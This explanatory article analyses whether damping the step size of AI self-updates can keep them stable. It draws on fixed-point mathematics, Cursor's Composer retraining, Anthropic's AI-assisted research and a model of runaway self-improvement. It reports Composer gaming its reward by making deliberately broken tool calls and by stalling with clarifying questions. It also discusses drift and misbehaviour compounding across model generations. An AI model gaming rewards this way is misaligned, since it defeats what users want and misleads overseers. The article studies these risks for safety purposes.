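# Damping the step size of AI self-updates as a safety measure

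## What is an AI self-update, and what would it mean to damp one?

Damping, also called relaxation, is a technique from numerical analysis. Many calculations improve a guess by applying the same rule to it repeatedly. Some overshoot, so that each new guess lands on the other side of the answer and further from it than the last. A damped calculation moves only part of the way towards each value the rule gives before applying the rule again.

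Some AI systems are now updated repeatedly, with each version helping to produce the next. The safety proposal is to damp these updates by applying only part of each change. No established research programme tests the whole idea. The evidence comes from the mathematics of repeated updates, theoretical models of self-improvement, work on models retrained on their own data, everyday training practice and some experiments on agents that modify themselves.

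A self-update is a change to an AI system that comes wholly or largely from the system itself, or from data that it generated or influenced. The change may affect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds), its stored memory or its tools, or it may be an entire successor model. If x is the current system, the update map T is the rule that returns its proposed replacement, T(x). Applying T repeatedly gives T(x), then T(T(x)), and so on, and a fault in one version can shape every later version. A system that T leaves unchanged, so that T(x) = x, is called a fixed point. A fixed point can be a bad system, such as a model that has settled into a bad habit its training no longer corrects.

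### Three kinds of self-update

The best-documented case of a deployed model learning from its users is Composer, the software company Cursor's coding model, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains it on live use. Cursor records how people respond to Composer's work and distils billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) into rewards, which are scores for good and bad behaviour. A training step then adjusts all the model's weights to make the rewarded behaviour more likely, a method called reinforcement learning, or RL. Before release, staff test the new version to check that it has not become significantly worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases it to users and uses their reactions in the next round of training. The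 cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship several versions in a day.

Retraining on live use produced modest gains in Cursor's A/B tests of Composer 1.5, which gave different users different versions. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues report no comparison between larger and smaller updates, so these figures don't show which step size is best.

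Cursor also describes two episodes in which training rewarded the wrong thing. Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer could therefore avoid a negative reward on a task it would probably fail by making a broken call, and it learned to do so on purpose. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. The second episode was subtler. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and code it never wrote could not lower its reward, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some questions are welcome when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive never reversed, and the editing rate fell steeply. Staff caught the decline through monitoring and rewrote the reward.

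Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such gaming harder to get away with than a simulated test does, because if the reward captures what people want, a higher score means a better model. That condition is far from guaranteed, and it failed in both episodes. Smaller updates would not have fixed either reward. The editing rate would still have fallen, but more slowly, which would have helped only by giving staff more time to notice.

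A model can also learn from its own outputs with no user involved. In the simplest version, a developer adds text written by one model to the training data of the next. More often, something filters the text first. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes the common form for mathematics and code: the model attempts problems, an automatic check marks the answers right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to right answers. Salvaggio quotes a technical paper that calls every improvement loop "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". These cases differ in their signal. Composer's is user behaviour, the mathematics model's is an answer checker, and a model retrained on its own unfiltered text has no outside signal.

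The third kind of self-update, in which a laboratory uses its current AI to build the next one, is slower and much larger. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most figures on this. Its *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), which describes Anthropic's stock-market filing, put Claude's share at over 90% by September and code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. The jump from eight times to 45 in one quarter means that either agents took over far more of the writing that summer or the two documents count code differently. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the real productivity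 gain, since lines of code measure quantity.

Writing code is only part of building a model, and Claude's share of the research is lower. Soni (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It collaborated on more than 90%, and none of the measured work ran fully autonomously. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Claude investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. Because Claude models did both the investigating and the rating, the steep rise is probably more trustworthy than the exact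 percentage.

The independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

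Whether Claude's successors already count as self-updates depends on how strictly one reads "largely". Claude writes most of the code, but people still choose most of the goals and make the final decisions. The loop is partly closed, and it was closing quickly during 2026.

### What the damping factor does

The damping factor α is the share of a proposed change that the developer applies:

new x = (1 − α)x + αT(x)

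A smaller α means stronger damping. With α = 1, the system adopts the whole proposed update, so there is no damping. With α = 0.2, it moves a fifth of the way, so if x were a single weight with the value 10 and the update proposed 14, the new value would be 10.8.

For Composer a developer could do this literally, by averaging the old and the new weights. The trouble is that behaviour does not follow weights in proportion. A fifth of the change in weights may produce almost none of the change in behaviour, or most of it, so it helps to measure the behaviour directly. The standard tool is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q. For each possible outcome, take its probability under P, multiply by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and add up the results:

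KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln[P(i)/Q(i)]

Suppose the old version of a coding model edits half the time and asks a question half the time in response to a certain request, and the new version edits 60% of the time and asks 40%. Then the divergence of the new version from the old is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or 0.109 − 0.089, which is about 0.02. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero.

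The divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift, which matters a good deal for small steps. A move from 50/50 to 55/45 is half as large as a move from 50/50 to 60/40, but its divergence is only a quarter as large, about 0.005. If the model instead reaches 60/40 in ten steps of one percentage point, each step has a divergence of about 0.0002, and the ten add up to about 0.002, a tenth of the divergence between the first version and the last. A developer who adds up the divergences of individual updates can therefore badly underestimate how much the model has changed.

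Nobody can average Claude with a successor that has a different design and new training data, so damping a laboratory's progress would have to mean limiting how much some measured property changes from one generation to the next. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a similar proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Laboratories would set limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning. Composer's five-hourly updates are reinforcement learning, so a limit on pretraining loss would not restrict them.

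### Smaller steps, longer intervals and later feedback

People who want self-updating AI to "slow down" may want each change to be smaller, which is damping, or they may want a longer update interval, the time between one applied self-update and the next. If Cursor shipped weekly, it would make one update in the time it could now make more than thirty, but each could still be as large as before. Halving the size of every update while shipping twice as often would change the model about as much per week, at least while the updates all push in the same direction.大Limiting total change therefore requires limiting the number of updates as well as their size.

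Feedback delay is the time, or the number of updates, between a change and the correction that responds to it. A longer delay also slows things down in a sense, but it is usually harmful because the correction is based on a situation that has already passed. Composer's users mostly react within an hour of a suggested edit, well within the five-hour cycle, so Cursor can train each version on reactions to that same version or one very close to it. If the data took three days to arrive and Cursor still shipped every five hours, each update would be based on reactions to a model about 14 versions old. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on data from a different version makes it more likely that a behaviour gets pushed past the point where it helps. They also expect the delay to grow as agents take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours or less often.

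Composer's editing rate kept moving the wrong way despite fast feedback, because the signal from users passed through the faulty reward. People corrected the problem more slowly, by watching the monitoring and changing the reward. If that takes five days, 24 updates go out in the meantime at one every five hours, but only five at one a day. A longer interval can therefore reduce the number of updates that go out before a correction, even when the reviewers work no faster.

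Anthropic faces a version of the same choice. The company reports in *When AI builds itself* that human code review has become a bottleneck now that Claude produces so much code. A laboratory in this position can wait for its reviewers, which lengthens the update interval, or go ahead without them, which lengthens the feedback delay.

### Four ways a repeated update can go wrong

Damping was invented to reduce oscillation. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is unclear and otherwise to make the edit. Suppose Composer asked too many questions, and staff penalised them so heavily that the next version edited everything without asking. Suppose staff then responded to complaints by changing the reward too far the other way. If they made only part of the correction each time, they would overshoot less, and the swings could die out.

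In runaway growth, each gain or deviation produces a larger one in the next cycle. The worry about AI that builds AI is that a better model speeds up research, which yields a bigger improvement, which speeds up research further. METR's finding of a doubled pace is consistent with runaway growth, but equally consistent with a one-off speed-up. Cotra (2026) writes in the subtitle of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if "acceleration compounds", a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

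Drift is change in goals or behaviour that accumulates over many updates, away from what somebody last approved, and it can happen without the change speeding up. Composer's falling editing rate was a small real example. A check against the previous version can easily miss drift. If a test cannot detect a loss of less than half a point, twenty updates in a row could each lose slightly less than that and pass, leaving the model nearly ten points worse in about four days. Anthropic describes a more serious possibility for AI that builds its successors, in which the rare misbehaviour of today's models compounds from one generation to the next while people understand it less and less. This scenario is not based on an experiment. If the misbehaviour reinforced itself, it would be runaway growth as well as drift.

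Loss of quality means that a model's outputs become less accurate or less varied as it learns from its own work. Salvaggio compares this sort of closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, until the echoes break apart into noise. This comparison conflates two kinds of failure. In microphone feedback, the signal gets louder on every pass, but a model that keeps relearning the phrases it already uses most can get worse without anything growing, much as a photocopy of a photocopy loses detail. The essay's main evidence is a study in which AI agents, given research questions from unpublished human papers, kept following approaches that had plainly failed. That is evidence about how well agents do research today, not about what happens to a model that trains on its own text.

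## How does damping make a repeated update settle down?

Repeated updates settle down without damping if the update map T is a contraction, meaning that applying T to any two systems leaves them at most L times as far apart as before, where L is a fixed number below 1. By the contraction mapping theorem, which Stefan Banach published in 1922, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates approach it from any starting system.

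Each update is at most L times as large as the one before. If L is 0.5 and the first update moves the system by 1, the later ones move it by at most 0.5, 0.25 and so on, for a total distance of at most 2. The system therefore closes in on some point, and T must leave that point unchanged. T cannot have a second fixed point, because it would have to bring the two closer together while leaving both where they are.

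*A Primer on Monotone Operator Methods* (Ryu and Boyd, 2016) derives a stopping rule from the same argument. The distance left to the fixed point is at most 1/(1 − L) times the size of the next proposed change. If L is 0.5, the bound is twice the change, but if L is 0.99, it is a hundred times the change. So when the updates get small, the system may be nearly settled, or it may be moving slowly towards a fixed point that is still far away.

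Nobody could check the contraction condition directly for Composer, since it covers every pair of possible versions. Damping is for updates that fail it.

### How damping changes the multiplier

Damping doesn't change an update's fixed points. If T(x) = x, the damped rule (1 − α)x + αT(x) also returns x. Conversely, if the damped rule returns x, then α(T(x) − x) must be zero, and since α isn't zero, T(x) = x. *CS726 Optional Lecture*, a set of University of Wisconsin lecture notes, gives this proof. This property is useful in engineering, because damping a calculation doesn't change its answer, but it is less reassuring for safety. If the update has a bad fixed point, damping leaves it in place and can even make it stable where undamped updates would have driven the system away from it.

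What damping does change is how the system behaves near a fixed point x*. Suppose the system is off by a small amount e. One undamped update multiplies that deviation by λ, the multiplier, so it proposes x* + λe. The damped rule keeps a share 1 − α of the old deviation and takes a share α of the new one:

new deviation = (1 − α)e + αλe = [1 − α(1 − λ)]e

The damped multiplier is therefore 1 − α(1 − λ), and small deviations die out if its size is below 1.

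As a hypothetical example of λ = −2, suppose Composer should ask a clarifying question on 10% of requests, and staff always correct it in the right direction but three times too strongly. If it asks on 11% of requests, one point too many, the correction subtracts three points and leaves it at 8%. The next correction adds six points, which takes it to 14%. The damped multiplier is 1 − 3α. The table shows the share of requests on which Composer asks, starting from 11%.

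| α | Damped multiplier | After updates 1 to 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 8, 14, 2, 26 |
| 2/3 | −1 | 9, 11, 9, 11 |
| 1/2 | −0.5 | 9.5, 10.25, 9.88, 10.06 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 10.7, 10.49, 10.34, 10.24 |

Any α below 2/3 makes the swings die out. At α = 1/3, the first update lands exactly on 10%, because a third of a correction that is three times too large is the right correction. A smaller α only slows the approach to 10%. At α = 0.1, Composer no longer overshoots, but the deviation takes 13 updates to fall below 1% of its original size.

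### Updates that go in circles

Changing one property of a model can affect another. Suppose two properties, u and v, should both be zero, and each update replaces u with −v and v with u. A system that starts at (1, 0) goes to (0, 1), then (−1, 0), then (0, −1), then back to (1, 0). It repeats this cycle forever, always at the same distance from the fixed point at (0, 0).

Multiplying by a real number can stretch, shrink or flip a deviation but can't rotate it by a quarter turn, so this case needs a complex number. Its size gives the deviation's growth and its angle gives the rotation. A quarter turn with no growth is multiplication by i, the square root of −1. With α = 0.5, the system moves only halfway from (1, 0) to (0, 1), to (0.5, 0.5). A straight line between two points on a circle passes inside the circle, and this halfway point is at 71% of the radius. Each further update shrinks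 the deviation by the same factor, so about 3% is left after ten.

For a complex λ, the square of the damped multiplier's size is

1 − 2α(1 − Re λ) + α²|1 − λ|²

where Re λ is the real part of λ. Subtracting 1 and dividing by α shows that this is below 1 when

α|1 − λ|² < 2(1 − Re λ)

With λ = i, |1 − λ|² is 2 and Re λ is 0, so any positive α below 1 works. With λ = −2, the condition becomes 9α < 6, so α must again be below 2/3. If a system has many multipliers, α must satisfy the condition for all of them.

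These calculations hold only near a fixed point, where an update behaves like multiplication. The Krasnosel'skii–Mann theorem covers any starting point, but it requires that T never increase the distance between two systems. If T meets this condition and has at least one fixed point, damped updates with any constant α strictly between 0 and 1 approach a fixed point. Rotations and reflections meet the condition, and Ryu and Boyd use both as examples of updates that need not settle without damping. The theorem does not cover the update with λ = −2, which increases distances, even though damping can stabilise it.

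The proof shows that a damped update reduces the squared distance to every fixed point by at least α(1 − α) times the square of the full change T would make. Squared distances can't fall below zero, so these changes must shrink towards zero. The product α(1 − α) is largest at α = 1/2, which makes 1/2 a natural first choice. But Ryu and Boyd warn that the proof generally can't be used to predict how fast a real calculation converges.

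Bravo and Cominetti (2016), in *Sharp convergence rates for averaged nonexpansive maps*, trace the theorem to 1955, when Krasnosel'skii proved it for α = 1/2. Schaefer soon extended it to other constant values. *The Geometry of Monotone Operator Splitting Methods* (2023) credits Groetsch with the general version, which lets α vary from one update to the next, provided that the sum of α(1 − α) over all the updates is infinite. If a developer halves α at every update, the sum is finite. The system will still come to rest, but possibly only because the updates have become too small to carry it to a fixed point.

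The theorem guarantees little about speed. Bravo and Cominetti study the size of the proposed change after n updates with a constant α, when the system stays inside a region of width D. The best general bound is

size of proposed change ≤ D / √(πnα(1 − α))

and they prove that no smaller constant would hold for every map and every α. To guarantee a proposed change below 1% of D takes about 12,700 updates at α = 0.5 and about 35,400 at α = 0.1. At Composer's pace of one update every five hours, 12,700 updates would take more than seven years. Most maps do far better than this worst case, and a contraction with L = 0.5 gets there in seven updates. But a developer who knows only that an update never expands distances has no right to expect it to settle quickly.

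### When no damping factor works

If the real part of λ is 1 or more, no positive α satisfies the stability condition, because the right-hand side is zero or negative and the left-hand side can't be negative. With λ = 1.5, for example, a damping factor of 0.1 gives a damped multiplier of 1.05, so the deviation still grows, but by 5% per update instead of 50%. This case corresponds to runaway growth in self-improving AI.

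When λ = 1, the system may have nowhere to settle. The Wisconsin notes give the example T(x) = x + 1, which keeps the distance between any two points the same but has no fixed point. Damping only slows this kind of steady drift. With α = 0.1, the system moves a tenth as far each time but continues in the same direction forever.

A more surprising failure comes from a game. One player chooses a number x and wants the product xy to be small, while the other chooses y and wants it to be large. Each repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that helps most, and they move at the same time. If α is the size of the step, the rule is

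new x = x − αy, new y = y + αx

The point (0, 0) is the only fixed point. The squares of the two new values add up to (1 + α²)(x² + y²), so the distance from (0, 0) grows by a factor of √(1 + α²) at every step, whatever α is. The undamped multipliers are 1 + i and 1 − i, whose real part is exactly 1. The players' combined step is always at right angles to the line from (0, 0), so it follows a tangent to the circle centered there and ends outside that circle.

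Smaller steps slow the players' movement away from (0, 0), but the distance still grows without limit. At α = 0.1 it grows by about 0.5% a step and doubles after 139 steps. At α = 0.01 it takes about 13,900 steps to double, so a tenth of the step size makes doubling take a hundred times as many steps.

Changing the update so that the second player responds to the first player's new position keeps the pair within a bounded distance of (0, 0) for any α below 2. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves this and shows that the players never settle, although the running average of their positions approaches (0, 0). According to *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021), people mostly use such alternating steps to train generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fake images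 and another learns to spot them.

Another fix is for each player to use its last direction of travel to predict the next. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) analyses this "optimistic" method, in which each player takes twice the current step and subtracts the previous one. At α = 0.1, the distance shrinks by about 0.5% a step in the long run under this method, whereas it grew by about 0.5% a step under the simple rule with the same step size.

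### Why smaller time steps can fail

Engineers who simulate blood in an artery face a version of this problem. They often use one program for the blood and another for the artery wall. In a loosely coupled scheme, each program runs once per time step and passes its result to the other. Shrinking the time step, the usual remedy for an unstable simulation, can make this scheme less stable.

The wall can't accelerate without pushing blood out of the way, so the blood acts as extra mass attached to the wall. Engineers call this the added-mass effect. Let m be the mass of the wall and M the added mass. A loosely coupled scheme works out the blood's resistance from the wall's previous acceleration, which in simplified form gives

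m × new acceleration = other forces − M × old acceleration

An error in the acceleration is therefore multiplied by −M/m at every time step. If the added mass is twice the wall's mass, the multiplier is −2, as in the Composer example. The ratio doesn't depend on the length of the time step, so halving the step doubles the number of multiplications in each simulated second, and the simulation diverges sooner.

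In *Added-mass effect in the design of partitioned algorithms for fluid-structure problems*, Causin, Gerbeau and Nobile prove for a simplified artery that such a scheme is unstable at any time step once M/m exceeds 1. Their formula gives an M/m of about 52 for a vessel 5 cm long and 0.5 cm in radius, with a wall 0.1 cm thick and as dense as blood, and about 204 if the vessel is 10 cm long. Causin and colleagues were surprised that length mattered, since a pressure wave travels down the artery at a finite speed.

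Damping helps here if engineers apply it to the exchange between the two programs. The programs pass results back and forth several times within one time step, moving only part of the way towards each new answer. *On the robustness of Dirichlet-Neumann coupling schemes for fluid-structure-interaction problems* (2025) confirms that without damping this exchange is also unstable when the ratio M/m exceeds 1, whatever the time step. With λ = −M/m, the stability condition becomes α < 2/(1 + M/m), so α must be below about 0.037 for the shorter artery and below 0.01 for the longer one. This fits the fuller simulations by Causin and colleagues, which needed more damping as the wall became lighter or the vessel longer.

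Causin and colleagues point out that smaller time steps do cure the instability of a wall that is heavy but very stiff. *A stable partitioned FSI algorithm for rigid bodies and incompressible flow* (2016) reports that, for solid bodies in a fluid, smaller time steps can usually overcome instabilities from the fluid's drag, but generally not those from added mass when the body is too light. Redesigning the exchange is another option. *A Stable Loosely-Coupled Dirichlet-Neumann Scheme for Fluid-Structure Interaction with Large Added Mass* (2025) describes a loosely coupled scheme that can stay stable even when the added mass is large, if one of its parameters stays within limits.

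Self-updating AI could have the same problem. If staff overcorrect each version because they are reacting to the one before, they can reduce the overcorrection by applying a smaller share of each correction, but not by shipping more often.

### Choosing α when λ is unknown

Engineers rarely know λ in advance, and nobody knows it for an AI system that retrains itself. But they can measure the residual, T(x) − x, which is the change that an undamped update would make. The residual is zero at a fixed point and usually shrinks as the system approaches one.

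The crudest method is backtracking, which starts with a large α and, if the residual doesn't shrink, undoes the update and tries a smaller α. In the λ = −2 example, α = 1 doubles the residual, but halving α to 0.5 shrinks it. When the real part of λ is 1 or more, backtracking keeps cutting α until the updates practically stop. That may be acceptable for a safety measure, but the system hasn't settled and will resume its old course if somebody raises α again.

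Aitken's rule estimates the right α from two residuals. If r is the residual before the last update and r′ the residual after it, the next damping factor is

new α = old α × r / (r − r′)

In the example, Composer asks on 11% of requests and the full correction would lower that to 8%, so r = −3. A step with α = 0.1 moves the rate to 10.7%, where the full correction would give 8.6%, so r′ = −2.1. The rule then gives α = 0.1 × 3/0.9 = 1/3, and the next update lands on exactly 10%. For a single multiplier λ, the rule always gives α = 1/(1 − λ), which makes the damped multiplier zero.

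That value isn't always between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 it is 10, so the damped update takes ten times T's step, because T moves in the right direction but covers only a tenth of the remaining distance. With λ = 1.5 it is −2, so the update takes twice T's step in the opposite direction. A fixed point with a multiplier above 1 is therefore reachable, but only by reversing the updates, and a developer who wanted a self-improving system to settle there would have to undo its improvements. Aitken's rule is also sensitive to noise. If the two residuals are nearly equal, a small measurement error in either can change α enormously, and measurements of a model's behaviour are noisy.

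When a system has several multipliers, a single α small enough to control one deviation can make another shrink more slowly. Suppose the multipliers are −2 and 0.9. The first deviation shrinks only if α is below 2/3, and α = 1/3 removes it in one update. But the same α raises the second multiplier from 0.9 to 0.967, so the second deviation takes 136 updates to fall to 1% of its size instead of 44.

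Anderson acceleration, which Donald Anderson published in 1965, recovers the lost speed. It stores the last few versions and their residuals, and finds weights, adding up to 1, that make the weighted sum of the residuals as small as possible. It then applies the same weights to T's proposed versions. In the Composer example, the two residuals are −3 and −2.1. Weights of about −2.33 and 3.33 cancel them, and applying these weights to the proposals of 8% and 8.6% gives 10%. If the update is exactly linear and has two different multipliers, three stored versions are enough to find the fixed point, while a single damping factor would need many updates.

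One of the weights in that example is negative and the other is well above 1, so the new version doesn't lie between the old version and the proposal. Anyone who damps updates to stay close to a tested version loses that closeness with Anderson acceleration. The method is designed to reach a known kind of answer quickly, and it can move toward a bad fixed point as readily as a good one.

### Damping inside a neural network

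In *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026) use damping inside a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. An ordinary transformer passes its internal state once through a stack of different layers, but this one passes it repeatedly through the same two layers until the state hardly changes, and then reads off the answer. The model has only seven million parameters, and they train it separately for each kind of puzzle, such as hard sudokus and mazes.

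On some inputs the state kept moving around a small region without settling. Movahedi and colleagues used the damped rule to remedy this. The proof that the rule works near a fixed point uses the same stability condition as above, and they present it as a classical result. They choose α automatically with a form of backtracking that reduces it only after repeated passes without improvement. In the sudoku tests, the network multiplies α by 0.997 whenever ten passes in a row fail to produce a new smallest residual. It stops when the largest change in the state falls below a tenth of the state's largest value, or when α becomes too small.

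The network solved 94.2% of the hard sudokus, against a published 74.7% for an earlier looped model of the same size. Most of that difference can't be due to damping, since the design differs in other ways too. A separate experiment isolated the effect of damping, with three runs of each variant. Accuracy averaged 90.3% with damping in both training and testing, and 87.2% with none. The runs within each variant differed by about as much as the averages did, so this is weak evidence of a gain. When the researchers switched damping on only for the test, the accuracy of networks trained without it fell to 83.8%, so adding damping to a finished system can evidently make it less accurate.

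When α fell more slowly, the network solved more puzzles but made more passes before stopping, which took more computation. Movahedi and colleagues also tried Anderson acceleration in preliminary experiments, but it complicated training and made convergence harder. They didn't compare the methods systematically, so the result is weak evidence about Anderson acceleration elsewhere. It does show that a method that works very well on a linear example can work less well in a neural network.

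The network has one large advantage over a self-updating AI system. Its weights don't change while it works on a puzzle, so the update map and its fixed points stay the same. When Cursor retrains Composer, users may respond differently to the new version, in which case the next update comes from a different map. Damping makes a system slower to follow a moving fixed point. Suppose the fixed point moves one unit per update, always in the same direction, and an undamped update jumps to where the fixed point had just been. The undamped system stays one unit behind, while a system with α = 0.1 ends up ten units behind.

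## Can damping stop runaway self-improvement, or only slow it?

Damping can only slow runaway self-improvement. Suppose a lucky discovery puts a laboratory's AI one month ahead of where it would have been, and the better AI speeds up research enough to put the next generation 1.5 months ahead, a multiplier of λ = 1.5. Without damping, the lead doubles in 1.7 updates and grows tenfold in 5.7. With a damping factor of α = 0.1, the multiplier falls only to 1.05, so the lead takes about 14 updates to double and 47 to grow tenfold. With α = 0.01, it takes 139 to double. The lead never shrinks, whatever the damping factor. The same is true of a harmful deviation, such as a flaw that makes each version a little worse at spotting the same flaw in its successor.

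So a great deal depends on whether real self-improvement has a multiplier above 1.

### Loops that settle without damping

When a model repeatedly improves its own work, the gains sometimes level off by themselves. In *Beyond Self-Consistency*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models solve competition mathematics problems. They then showed each model its previous solution and asked it to solve the problem again, repeating this step ten times without telling the model whether the earlier attempt was right.

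They describe the process with two numbers. The fix rate f is the chance that a revision corrects a wrong answer, and the break rate b is the chance that it spoils a correct one. If a share p of the answers is correct now, the share after one more revision is

new p = (1 − b)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − f − b)p

Suppose that in each round a model fixes a fraction f of its wrong answers and breaks a fraction b of its right ones. Its accuracy p stops changing when it breaks as many answers as it fixes, which happens at p = f/(f + b). Each round multiplies the gap between the current accuracy and this level by 1 − f − b. Neither f nor b can be negative, so the multiplier can't exceed 1, and this loop can't run away.

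Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, fixed 3.84% of its wrong answers per revision and broke 1.96% of its correct ones, and the researchers calculated a balance point of 65.4%. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 63.6% over ten revisions. At constant rates, the model would have closed only about 45% of the gap to the balance point, but it closed 84%. The formula is evidently better at predicting final accuracy than how fast the model reaches it. Accuracy can also end up lower than it started. When the researchers showed the model a solution to an unrelated problem, it fixed 14.4% of its wrong answers per revision but broke 13.8% of its correct ones, and accuracy fell to 50.6%.

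Damping wouldn't change any of these end points. If a developer accepted a random tenth of the revisions, f and b would both fall to a tenth, and f/(f + b) would stay the same. To get a better end point, the developer has to change that ratio, for instance by rejecting revisions that spoil correct answers, which requires a way to recognise them.

Repeated editing of text also levels off. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to improve the abstracts of 50 machine learning papers and fed each revision back to it for ten rounds. The first revision changed about 6% of the text. At the model's default settings, the amount changed then fell towards a floor of 0.7%, with the excess over that floor shrinking by about 60% each round. When the researchers removed the randomness from the model's choice of words, every abstract reached a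 version that the model left unchanged, after an average of 2.6 rounds. In a sample of ten abstracts, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the tenth version every time, although this may only show that the two models favour similar writing.

In these experiments the model's weights stayed the same, so a better answer or a better abstract didn't make the model better at revising. Wu, Wang and colleagues also tried to change this by training the model on its own revisions. They prove that, under idealised assumptions, this training moves the model's first attempt towards the accuracy that the original model would reach after endless revision. That accuracy, the original balance point, would then be a ceiling. After training and ten further revisions, Qwen3-4B averaged 67.4% on the same two competitions, two points above the estimated ceiling. Each competition has about thirty questions, so two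 points is little more than one question and hardly counts against the theorem.

### Burtsev's threshold

A laboratory that uses its AI to build the next one is in a different position, because the system it improves then does more of the improving. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks when this feedback amplifies a small gain and when the gain fades. Burtsev measures capability by how cheaply an AI can complete a fixed set of research tasks, on a logarithmic scale, and uses four quantities:

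- The recursive gain a is the proportional increase in research productivity from one more unit of capability, if the laboratory can make full use of it.
- The closure χ is the share of that increase, from 0 to 1, that survives testing, integration, training and deployment and so reaches the successor.
- The hardening σ is the proportional fall in research productivity per unit of capability because the easier discoveries are gone.
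- The delay τ is the time before an improvement in capability returns as faster research.

Suppose capability goes up by 0.01, with a = 3 and σ = 2. Harder problems make research 2% less productive, and better AI would make it 3% more productive if the whole gain got through the pipeline. The lead fades if only half of the gain gets through, because 1.5% is less than the 2% loss, but it grows if 90% gets through, because the gain is then 2.7%.

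In general, if capability advances at speed v, a small lead over the expected path changes at the rate

−vσ × (lead now) + vχa × (lead at time τ ago)

The minus term is there because a laboratory that is ahead already faces harder problems. The plus term is there because a laboratory that was ahead some months ago has better AI to do its research now. On the borderline the lead is constant, so its present and past values are equal, and the two terms cancel when χa = σ. Burtsev therefore defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

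R = χa/σ

Small gains grow if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. The speed v drops out because it multiplies both terms. A laboratory that doubles its computing power and staff both meets the harder problems and gets the benefits of better AI twice as fast, so the balance between them doesn't change.

The same cancellation undermines attempts to stop runaway growth by slowing research. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin to build their own successors. A slowdown that cut all research equally would lower v and leave R unchanged. Damping has the same effect when the unused part of each change returns in the next proposal.

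Discarding changes for good, by contrast, lowers χ. With a = 3 and σ = 2, R falls below 1 once less than two thirds of the potential gain gets through. A laboratory could do this by selling its newest model to customers while keeping its own researchers on an older one. Human review can unintentionally have the same effect. Burtsev points out that review may become a bottleneck as the volume of AI-written work grows, and Anthropic already reports such a bottleneck for code. Automating that review would raise χ, so a laboratory could push R above 1 by fixing what looks like an ordinary management problem.

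When R is above 1, the delay limits how fast a lead can grow. However fast the research itself, each trip round the loop multiplies the lead by about R at most and takes at least τ, so the growth rate can't exceed

ln R / τ

If R is 1.5 and the delay τ is half a year, a lead takes at least 10 months to double. If τ is one year, it takes at least 20 months. A longer delay helps here, unlike a delay in correcting a fault, but it doesn't bring R below 1.

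A system just over the threshold is hard to recognise. If vσ is 1 per year, R is 1.1 and τ is half a year, a lead takes almost 11 years to double, and nobody could distinguish that from ordinary progress using benchmarks. A laboratory with a huge budget can advance quickly even with R well below 1. Finding out which side of the threshold Anthropic is on would require measuring a, χ and σ over several generations of models.

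Burtsev also ran the model forward in time. In these scenarios, χ starts at one half and rises with capability, while σ grows without limit as capability approaches a ceiling. R can rise above 1 for a while but must eventually fall back unless a scientific breakthrough raises the ceiling. The table gives the time to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and the time from there to superintelligence. The peak values of R follow from Burtsev's formula.

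| Scenario | a | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
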